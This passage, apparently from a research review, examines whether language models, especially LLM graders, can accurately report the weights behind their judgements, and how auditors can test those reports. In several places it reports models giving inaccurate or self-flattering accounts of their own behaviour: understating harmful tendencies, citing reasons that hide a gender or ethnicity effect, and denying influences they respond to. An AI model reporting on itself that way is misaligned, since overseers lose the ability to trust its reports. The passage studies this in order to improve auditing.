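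They then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written each response. This time, the stated priorities did correspond to the ratings. People who said they prioritised a quality tended to favour responses from models that others considered strong on it.

The improvement supports the view that the text features were poor measures of what people meant, because a better measure of the qualities shouldn't have helped much if the participants had simply lacked insight. This is easy to believe for a quality such as factuality, which is hard to calculate from the wording of a response. A researcher using only the text features could have concluded that people don't know what they want from an AI response, when the problem was largely with the measurements.

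The evidence doesn't rule out poor insight, though. The second measure describes a model's general reputation, not the response that someone rated. A model with a reputation for factual answers may also write better answers in other ways, and Chen and colleagues list such a shared impression of quality as a rival explanation. The participants also stated their priorities before rating anything, so any match shows that they knew their general preferences, not that they could explain particular ratings.

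Length is a clearer case. The priorities people stated in the survey did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but the survey never asked about length, so they hadn't denied using it. Some participants brought it up themselves in their comments on conversations. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. So at least some people could say something true about how they used length when they commented on actual responses.

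All this personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points. One reason the gain from personal information was small is that the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weights well. Poor estimates also lower the correlation between reported and fitted weights, so a study with few judgements per person can make people look less self-aware than they are.

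### Choosing the criteria to fit the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found that people may adjust their criteria to suit the candidate they prefer. In one experiment, participants compared a man and a woman applying to be police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other was well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. Participants judged each applicant's strengths accurately, but tended to decide that the job required whatever credentials the man had.

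A participant who chose an educated man and said "education matters most in this job" would have given a reason that fitted the choice and that many people would accept. Asking participants how much weight they gave each criterion would not expose the bias, because they could report a high weight on education, which would be consistent with their choice. The bias becomes visible only when the researcher makes the woman the educated candidate and participants rate education as less important. This differs from choice blindness, where people justify a choice they never made, because these participants did prefer the candidate they were defending.

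When Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicants' genders, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the bias and were not just an excuse for it afterwards. As with the students who memorised details, the improvement came from changing how people judged. Once participants had committed to their criteria, they could no longer adjust them to fit the male applicant.

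Committing to criteria in advance works only if it fixes what people would otherwise adjust. An employer who promises to consider both education and experience, but doesn't say which counts for more, can still give more weight to whichever the preferred candidate has. A rubric that lists criteria without weights leaves a grader the same freedom, as Pan and colleagues found when models picked winners that their rubrics didn't determine. Even with fixed weights, an employer can judge the same degree more generously when the preferred candidate holds it.

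## Can a language model report the weights it uses?

Psychologists can only estimate the weights behind a person's choices, but researchers can train a language model to use weights they have chosen and then ask it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models.

They invented 100 choosers with names from stories and gave each one a type of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

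score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale, and each w is the weight for that attribute. A negative weight means the character wants less of that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 90 for natural light, and two flats differ only in these. The first, with 0.9 for area and 0.5 for light, scores −54 + 45 = −9. The second, with 0.2 for area and 0.3 for light, scores −12 + 27 = 15, so Macbeth picks the smaller, darker flat.

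The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices as each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

Finally, in separate conversations, they showed each model a pair of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told the model not to state its choice, so the conversation contained no earlier choice from which it could infer the weights. The table gives the correlations between reported and fitted weights, including those after further training on reports.

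| Weights and stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, guessed by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights never trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights never trained in, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

### What the random weights rule out

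Most people want a large flat, so a model that guesses Macbeth's weights from common sense will say that floor area counts in a flat's favour. Because the weights are random, this guess is wrong as often as it is right. Over 100 characters, such guesses should not correlate with the weights, and the untrained models' guesses showed almost no correlation. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.10 may come from ordinary preferences that remained after the training.

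This comparison with an outsider is a strong control for common sense, and the models that had learned the choices did far better than the outsider. Their reports were still rough, because a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the fitted ones.

To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights originally drawn for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The resulting correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes, though those people had no such training.

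### Weights that nobody trained in

An auditor would care more about the last two rows of the table, because nobody trains a grader to use randomly drawn weights. For these rows, Plunkett and colleagues used 100 new characters in scenarios such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no examples of these characters' choices, so they had to rely on their own assumptions about what each one would want.

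Here the weights are no longer random, and common sense can produce both the choice and the report. An assumption that people like cheap cereal would lead GPT-4o to pick the cheaper box for Valjean and also to report that price matters to him. Another model, or a person, might have guessed the same weights. The untrained GPT-4o can't serve as the outsider this time, because it would probably make much the same choices. The reported correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because there is no comparison with a real outsider.

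The rise to about 0.70 is more interesting, since training on one set of characters improved reports about another. But the rise could partly reflect models understanding the question better. A model asked "how heavily" it weighs price might answer 90 when the correct answer on the scale is −90. Suppose a model's fitted weights for five attributes of a flat are 80, 60, −70, −90 and −30, and it reports 80, 60, 70, 90 and 30. The size of every weight is right, but the correlation is about −0.09 because three signs are wrong. Around half of the correct answers in the report training were negative, so the training could have taught a model to use minus signs, which would raise the correlation even if the model learned nothing new about its choices.

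Comparing the sizes of the weights separately from their signs would help test this explanation, as would asking a different model to guess the same weights after it had also practised on example reports. If its guesses improved as much, the training would have taught the models how to express common sense as numbers.

### A stored fact about Macbeth

Even for the random weights, an accurate report might not come from the process that makes the choices. Training on Macbeth's choices could have made the model choose small flats when playing Macbeth and, separately, stored the fact that Macbeth likes small flats. If so, the model would retrieve that fact when asked for the weights.

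Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing and accept that it could explain results they had published with colleagues. Their example is a model trained to take risks, which may also learn "I am risk-seeking" as a fixed fact. If it stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking. They compare this to someone who has read that people use a certain mental shortcut and correctly says "I'm probably using it now" without noticing themselves use it.

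The fact that the model reports might be about Macbeth rather than about the model. A person who had read 50 of Macbeth's choices could say that he prefers small flats, but we wouldn't call that self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues kept the choices out of the conversation, but the model had been trained on them. One possible check uses the fact that the models learned the weights imperfectly. Suppose the researchers drew a weight of 90 for Macbeth's preference for light, but GPT-4o chooses as though the weight were 60. A report nearer to 60 would be better evidence of self-knowledge than a report nearer to 90.

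The source of a true report matters to an auditor because a stored fact is useful only while it remains true. A grader's weights can change with a new prompt, a new kind of text or an update to the model, and a stored fact may not change with them. An auditor who checked the report under one rubric would then have no reason to trust it under another.

Causal bypassing can also affect rationales. Morris and Plunkett point out that a hint in a prompt may cause a model both to use the hint and to mention it, without the use causing the mention. This may be why GPT-5.5 often mentioned citations, even when it called a tie.

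### Two stricter standards

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on something inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal. They consider Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind and think it handles this condition well.

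The second condition is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent something about its own internal states, not merely use them. A model that labels a film review as negative also uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues think the study of weights doesn't meet this condition, because the model may just be retrieving a stored description.

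Experiments by Singh and colleagues show that a test can easily fail the first condition. In one earlier kind of test, researchers calculated a label for each sentence from a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input could predict such labels about as well, so its success need not reflect knowledge of its own activity. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

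A grader's report about a single answer has the same weakness, because the grader can simply judge the answer again.

Singh and colleagues also studied tests in which researchers add the internal pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a model's processing and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Morris and Plunkett had called this the only kind of experiment that effectively ruled out causal bypassing, though they later added a note that it might not. Singh and colleagues added a condition with no change to the model's internal activity, only a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when given a third option for manipulation by the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection, so they may have detected that something was unusual without detecting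 what it was.

An auditor probably doesn't need the grader to perform second-order computation. A report that changes whenever the grader's weights change is useful, whether or not the grader represents its own states in the strict sense. Singh and colleagues' first condition matters more, as does Morris and Plunkett's requirement that the report depend on the process it describes.

The other stricter standard is to use an outsider that is as similar as possible to the model under test. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) applies this standard to 21 open models. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not. They calculated how much more probable each model made one sentence than the other, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model has privileged access to its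 own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a similar model's.

A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers allowed for similarity, models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. Some of the other models were copies of the same model trained from a different random starting point. The correlations between answers and probabilities were low, never above 0.25, even when both came from the same model. In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continued a text, and again they had no advantage in predicting themselves. The texts included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could make all the models agree.

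Judging grammar is a different task from reporting weights, and a negative result in older open models doesn't show that newer ones would fail. But it does show that an advantage over a very different model can be misleading. If Claude describes its own grading better than a small Llama model does, Claude may just be better at guessing, or the two may have different ideas of good writing. A comparison with a closely related model would be more convincing.

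### Looking for a shared computation

The question of whether a report depends on the process it describes is partly a question about what happens inside the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined this by repeating the experiment with the fictional characters on open models, whose internal processing they could inspect and change. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original model as it was. (These are the numbers that make up the network, not the importance of an attribute.)

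Models of every size in the Qwen 3 family learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between fitted and intended weights. In the first comparison of sizes, only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with those weights, which is worse than random guessing, and nobody has explained why.

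After the researchers tuned the training settings, the 32-billion-parameter model did much better, but its reports became accurate only late in training. At step 1,000, its fitted weights already correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its fitted weights at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had never trained the model on reports.

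The 0.83 is probably inflated, because Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings and picked the best by a score that counted accurate reports as well as accurate choices. They also calculated a correlation for each character and averaged the results, so 0.83 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.54. The contrast between the two stages of training is still striking, because an auditor who watched only the choices would have seen a modest improvement and had no reason to expect the reports to improve so much.

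A similar contrast appeared across separate runs of Gemma 4. Among the runs that learned the choices well, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model gave reports with a correlation of at least 0.8, while all the other runs stayed at or below 0.3. How well a model makes decisions is therefore a poor guide to how well it can describe them.

To find what had changed inside the Qwen model, Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter from successive layers to see when the learned preferences disappeared. The model that reported accurately held its preferences five or six layers earlier than the one that didn't. They suspect this matters because the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

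An experiment on a smaller model, which ordinarily couldn't report its weights, supports this. Training adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate, while training only later layers gave correlations around or below zero. Changing where the model could store its preferences therefore changed how well it could report them, which is better evidence than a difference between two models.

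For their main test, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the stage of training when reports were poor and the other from the stage when they were accurate. The researchers estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others.

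They also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This suggests that choosing and reporting use some of the same parts.

This evidence weakens the objection about stored facts, at least for these models. The objection depends on the model keeping a description of Macbeth's preferences separate from whatever drives its choices. If the same stored preference feeds both the choice and the report, changing it should change both, so the report is more than a fixed description. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two tasks can share some components and still use separate copies of the preference.

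The method can't yet certify an individual model either. The two groups' similarity scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but have little to do with how it chooses. Within a single model, the similarity score was only weakly correlated with how well the model reported each character's weights (0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38).

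Before any training, the Qwen models larger than 0.6 billion parameters already reported the weights behind their choices better than chance, and accuracy rose with model size. Atkinson and colleagues attribute this to common sense that shapes both choices and reports. Their explanation supports the doubt about GPT-4o's report on Valjean's cereal.

Letting the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering also kept its reports fairly accurate at the stages where they had otherwise been poor. It may have tried out some choices in its reasoning and worked out the weights from them. Or reasoning may have made it fall back on common sense for both choices and reports, which would make them match again. It is hard to tell from a single run.

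*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution in interpreting success on a narrow internal test. The researchers disturbed OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time with one method of disturbance and 37.7% with another. Early in training, the model's answers were no better than chance, even though a simple classifier reading its internal activity found the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time.

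So the information was present long before the model could report it, and it was easy to read out. A grader's weight for clarity is probably much harder to find, because it describes how the grader's verdicts would vary over many answers, and no single grading run contains that.

### Tests on recent models

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models can predict such tendencies in themselves. They ran nine evaluations on twelve set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when a user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar measured this rate for each exam subject, asked the model to predict its rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. The evaluation measured rates of behaviour rather than weights, but both describe what a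 model does over many cases.

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when they were asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

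Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than that of other models. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so almost nothing in them was specific to the model that made them. The three frontier models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

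One possible sign of self-knowledge was that predictions based on the exact questions still added a little information after the researchers allowed for the average behaviour of other models (partial correlation 0.12). However, this could also come from reading the questions well.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that they predicted lower rates on evaluations where a high rate was harmful. The difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description. A grader might similarly understate how much weight it gives to length or a famous author's name. If so, an auditor could get a less flattering but equally informative answer by asking how model graders usually behave.

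These results look much worse than Plunkett and colleagues', but the studies are compatible. GPT-4o had just learned Macbeth's weights from 50 examples in nearly the same format as the question, whereas an ordinary model has had no comparable training on how often it gives in to users. Common sense was also a good guide to the choices when Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences they hadn't trained in, but it seems to be a poor guide to the behaviours that Blandfort and Pawar measured.

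They also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions of the kind of behaviour in the records, but it also changed that behaviour, so a model could end up describing what it used to do. The same problem could affect the training on reports in *Self-Interpretability*, because Plunkett and colleagues appear to have fitted the weights to choices that the models made before that training. Measuring the choices again afterwards would show whether the improved reports still matched how the models chose.

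### From five attributes to free text

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the weights model graders report with weights fitted to their verdicts. Cao and colleagues have already fitted such weights, and their results show how accurate a report would have to be. The fitted weights of different graders had an average correlation of 0.61. A grader could therefore typically reach about 0.61 by reporting another grader's weights, without any information about its own. The correlation of 0.54 that was impressive in Macbeth's case would be disappointing here because it falls below that baseline.

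Even when two graders picked different winners, they agreed about which response had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weight the attributes, and a grader with self-knowledge should be able to report where its own weights are unusual. For instance, Gemma 3 27B puts empathy above correctness, which an outsider would be unlikely to guess. If Gemma reported this, it would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a high overall correlation.

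But a grader may not have a single set of weights to report. Macbeth always used the same five weights and added up the results, because the researchers had designed him to. Cao and colleagues note that a grader may weigh attributes differently for different queries, or combine them in ways that no weighted sum can capture. Stating the criteria in a rubric doesn't determine the weights either. When they gave Qwen 3.5 4B a rubric naming the six most important attributes for matching a set of reference verdicts, its verdicts agreed with them more often, but its fitted weights moved further from the target weights.

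The question GPT-4o answered also listed every attribute that could matter, along with its exact value, as in the study of people choosing homes. A grader reading prose has no such list, and it may react to features that have no common name, such as a particular rhythm or a way of opening paragraphs. If an auditor asks for weights on accuracy, clarity and thoroughness, the grader's report would omit the influence of such a feature even if all three weights were right. Leaving the list open might not help, because the grader would still have to describe the feature in words.

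Training a grader to report its weights is also harder. Plunkett and colleagues had correct answers to train on because they had drawn the weights themselves. For an ordinary grader, the auditor would have to estimate the weights first, and the grader would learn any mistakes in those estimates. If a regression mistakenly attributed an effect of length to clarity, the grader would learn to report that it values clarity, and comparing its reports with the same regression would seem to confirm this.

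For a fairer test, researchers could train a grader on verdicts about prose that follow hidden random weights for features such as use of examples, sentence length and formality, and then ask the grader what it rewards. They could include a feature that is easy to measure but hard to name, and check whether someone else could predict the grader's verdicts from its description of that feature. The weights would still be learned in a laboratory, but the test would show whether the results for Macbeth's flats hold when the grader has to find the attributes in the text for itself.

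## Using the grader's answers as hypotheses to test

A grader's description of its own criteria costs only a few questions and is often partly right, so it is worth collecting even if it may be no better than a guess. The auditor can treat each stated criterion as a hypothesis about how the scores will change when the text does. A combined audit could go like this:

1. Ask the grader, in several fresh conversations and with neutral wording, how much weight it gives to each feature. Collect its rationales for a sample of verdicts too.
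2. Give a second model the same rubric and ask it to guess the grader's weights. This outsider sees none of the grader's verdicts or rationales.
3. Add features that neither model named, such as known biases or anything that varies a lot between the answers.
4. Perturb each feature in a new set of answers, with placebo edits and repeated runs.
5. Compare the measured effects with the grader's report and with the outsider's guess.

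Before running any perturbations, the auditor should save both lists and decide what would count as a match. Committing to hiring criteria in advance stopped people from adjusting them to suit a candidate. An auditor who has already seen the effects could similarly decide that the grader meant brevity by "clarity".

The results apply to only one grader. Cao and colleagues found that graders' fitted weights differed even when they all used the same attribute ratings, with an average correlation of 0.575.

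### An audit with five features

Suppose an auditor is testing a grader of short explanations like the one about bread. The numbers here are again invented. The auditor asks the grader to divide 100 points among five features according to how much each affects its scores, and asks the outsider to guess the same weights. The auditor then edits 200 answers for each feature. The measured effect is the number of points an answer gains on a ten-point scale from having more of the feature, minus the effect of a placebo edit.

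| Feature | Grader's report | Outsider's guess | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 | 45 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 25 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 25 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Length | 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Formatting | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |

The grader's report correlates with the measured effects at 0.54, and the outsider's guess at 0.65. The report therefore gives no evidence that the grader knows its own criteria better than an outsider could guess them. Both lists correctly put accuracy first but miss length, which had the second-largest effect.

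Five features are far too few to show that the outsider's list describes the grader more accurately than the grader's own report does. The two lists are identical except that the outsider's gives five more points to accuracy and five fewer to clarity. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.54 from five pairs runs from about −0.65 to 0.96, so the true match could be anywhere from very poor to nearly perfect. If the auditor shuffled the five measured effects among the features at random, the grader's report would match them at least this well 20% of the time.

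A single feature can also determine the result. Without length, the correlations would be 0.87 for the grader and 0.95 for the outsider, so an auditor who left length out because both models described it as unimportant would have concluded that the grader describes itself well.

Editing more answers would make the estimate of each effect more precise, but there would still be only five features. Testing more features would help, but slowly. With the 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues used, the interval around 0.54 would still run from about 0.37 to 0.67. It is more useful to find features on which the grader's and the outsider's answers differ, and check which answers are right. Here the answers barely differ, so the test had little chance of showing that the grader's contain information the outsider's lack.

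The finding about length is more reliable because it comes from 200 answers rather than from the correlation. If the standard error is 0.14, as in the earlier padding example, the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.62 points for length and −0.22 to 0.32 for formatting. The formatting interval is too wide to confirm that formatting hardly matters.

As in the bread example, padding could also work by making answers seem more complete. To measure faithfulness, Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, which is doubtful for length and completeness.

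### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Instead of comparing weights, an auditor can test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In a typical task, a model read a patient's details, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanation removes:

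gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge. It is good evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But as with Valjean's cereal, a single opinion, such as that chest pain matters more than age, could shape both the answer and the explanation. The explanation would be useful to an auditor whether or not it reflects self-knowledge.

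Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and model graders predict a model's answers to new questions, but the size of the measured benefit depended on how the researchers constructed those questions.

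To apply this method to a grader, an auditor could give one predictor the grader's self-report and another the outsider's guess, then ask both which of two answers the grader will prefer. When the predictors disagree, the grader's actual choices would show whether the self-report adds anything.

### Starting from the grader's mistakes

In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a grader's explanations as a source of hypotheses. It starts with pairs of answers in which one is better. A "teacher" model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrites the worse answer to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for length, while trying to keep the answer wrong. When the grader prefers the rewritten answer, the system collects the grader's explanation and asks the grader to explain further. The teacher reads these explanations and names any new biases they suggest.

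The system then tests each suggested bias on a separate benchmark. The teacher rewrites the worse answers to appeal to that bias, and the system keeps the bias if the grader makes more mistakes on the rewritten answers than on the originals. For seven small graders, it kept between 14 and 48 biases each, including a preference for novelty. The rewrites raised the graders' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Asking for the further explanation increased the number of biases kept from 25 to 27 for one grader and from 43 to 48 for another.

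The list is a good source of features to test, but the system's own test is too lenient to show that they bias the grader. It counts any rise in the error rate, so a suggestion with no real effect could pass about half the time. It also has no placebo rewrite, and a rewrite by a much larger model may be more persuasive whatever bias it targets. Lai and colleagues also didn't compare these suggestions with those of a teacher that hadn't read the grader's explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed.

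The rewrites also made answers longer, which may explain part of their effect. On another benchmark, the rewrites raised the error rates of two graders by 21.5 and 20 points, but by only 3.0 and 1.4 points when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the key to the increase, even though most of the increase disappeared. The test can't show how much of the original effect came from length, because cutting off the end of an answer also damages it.

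### Checked rules for harm graders

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) turned explanations into rules that predict a grader's verdicts. They studied Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two graders that label text as harmful or harmless.

The first algorithm, CLoVE, explains one verdict at a time. A separate language model proposes reasons for each possible label. LIME, a standard tool, then finds the words in the text that most affect the verdict. Finally, a language model discards any reason that these words don't support.

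In one example, a grader wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE attributes this label to the cutting off of heads and the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context. The words "cut off" support the part about cutting and imagery, and "fish" and "cooking" support the part about culinary context.

The second algorithm, GloVE, combines many such explanations. It groups similar reasons, has a language model suggest labels for each group, and picks the label that follows from the most reasons in the group. After several rounds, this produces a list of rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

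Gajcin and colleagues measured the rules' fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the rules and the grader give the same label. Across seven benchmarks, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.97 for LlamaGuard. The highest figures come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a rule that labeled everything harmful would do about as well. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, fidelity was 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for LlamaGuard. An older method that builds its rules from individual words was at least as accurate as GloVE for LlamaGuard on six of the seven benchmarks, though it did much worse for Granite Guardian.

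The rules were also hard to use. Eighteen people tried to predict a grader's labels for ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with the older method's rules 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guesses would be right about half the time.

Gajcin and colleagues used a separate model to propose the reasons for a grader's decisions, because harm graders often output only a label. Those reasons are closer to an outsider's guesses that have been checked, so even perfect fidelity wouldn't show that the grader knows its own criteria.

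The check tests influential words and doesn't include a new edit for each concept. If deleting "cooking" changes the verdict, the grader may be responding to the culinary context or just to that word. An auditor could find out which by describing a kitchen without using the word and running the grader again. The paper describes its concepts as causally sufficient to flip the verdict, but the check can't establish that. The method would also work poorly for length or clarity, since neither is a property of any particular word.

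### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

In their automated search for unmentioned cues, Arcuschin and colleagues tested each proposed feature by editing it, as in the combined audit. The model that proposed the features read only 30 inputs, such as loan applications. It didn't see the decisions or the reasoning, so its proposals were guesses. For each feature, it also wrote instructions for adding it to an input and removing it. Another model checked whether the edits changed anything else, and this check removed 42% of the proposed features.

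The system then compared the decisions on the two versions of each application. Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of an effect. If b applications succeed only with the feature and c succeed only without it, an approximate form of the test that the researchers used (McNemar's test) is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose 80 of 1,000 applications are approved only with the feature and 45 only without it. The feature raises the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, and z is about 3.1. Chance would produce a difference this large about 0.2% of the time. This would be convincing for a single feature, but an auditor who tests 50 features will probably find a few false effects at the usual 5% threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by the number of features. With 50 features, the threshold would be 0.1%, and this result would not pass.

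The reported influences were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. A third of the 95% intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the intervals treat the two versions as independent samples, ignoring the pairing that makes the tests sensitive.

The system also drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of the decisions that flipped. This rule suits a search for unmentioned influences, but it can hide false denials, because the researchers' definition of citing a feature includes dismissing it as "not a factor". If a grader often wrote "length is not a factor" while rewarding length, the system could drop length from the list. An auditor of self-reports should record separately whether the grader cites a feature as a reason, denies using it or doesn't mention it.

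A feature the grader doesn't mention can affect how it applies a criterion it does mention. In one example, a loan application listed a janitor's income as $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, flagged possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. Neither explanation is obviously bad when read alone. Across 1,490 applications, describing the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority raised the approval rate by 6 percentage points, but the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the decisions that changed.

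The grader's internal activity may point to features that the proposing model missed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate this activity into text, though the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful translations. An auditor would still have to test any feature that a translation suggested. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey of Anthropic sees a growing need to improve and evaluate methods for inspecting a model's internal activity.

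### When to ask and when to perturb

Perturbation takes much more work than asking the grader. In the five-feature audit, the auditor needs scores for 200 original answers, 1,000 edited ones and 1,000 placebos. Scoring each three times takes 6,600 grader runs, and the edits also have to be written and checked.

Questioning alone is enough when the auditor can check the grader's explanation by reading. Suppose a rubric rewards "complete" answers, meaning answers that cover every part of the question, and the grader's rationale is that the bread answer is incomplete because it cites no sources. The auditor can compare the rationale with the rubric and see that the grader has misread it. The rubric needs clearer wording whether or not the missing sources lowered the score. The auditor can also check whether a sentence discussed in the rationale actually appears in the answer. If it doesn't,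 the wrong answer may have ended up in the prompt.

Questioning a grader can't establish that a feature has no influence. Suppose a university wants to assure students that their names don't affect their marks. The grader's answer that it ignores names is poor evidence, as is the absence of names from its rationales. Perturbing the names gives much better evidence, but it can only set an upper limit on the effect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that a test of one feature on 1,600 pairs, with a fifth of the decisions flipping, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.1 percentage points. With 400 pairs, the difference would have to be 6.3 points for the same chance of detection. The university would therefore have to decide in advance how large an effect it could tolerate.

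Perturbation is also necessary when a grader's scores are used to train another model, because that model can learn to exploit any feature that raises its score, even one the grader doesn't mention.

If a feature must have no influence, the auditor can remove it, as Zhao and colleagues did with citations. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) automated removal in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. In their method, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes any information that the explanation doesn't credit, and the first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation.

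They tested this on questions with a hint that had previously changed the model's answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation that Matton and colleagues use to measure faithfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.87. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48. The improvement came from changing the answer to fit the explanation, so it doesn't show that the model got better at describing what influences it.

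The method suits names and labels, which are easy to delete, but it can't remove the length of an answer. Also, if a brief explanation leaves out a relevant fact, the second model will delete that fact.

### Signs of a failed audit

Some results suggest that the audit itself has gone wrong:

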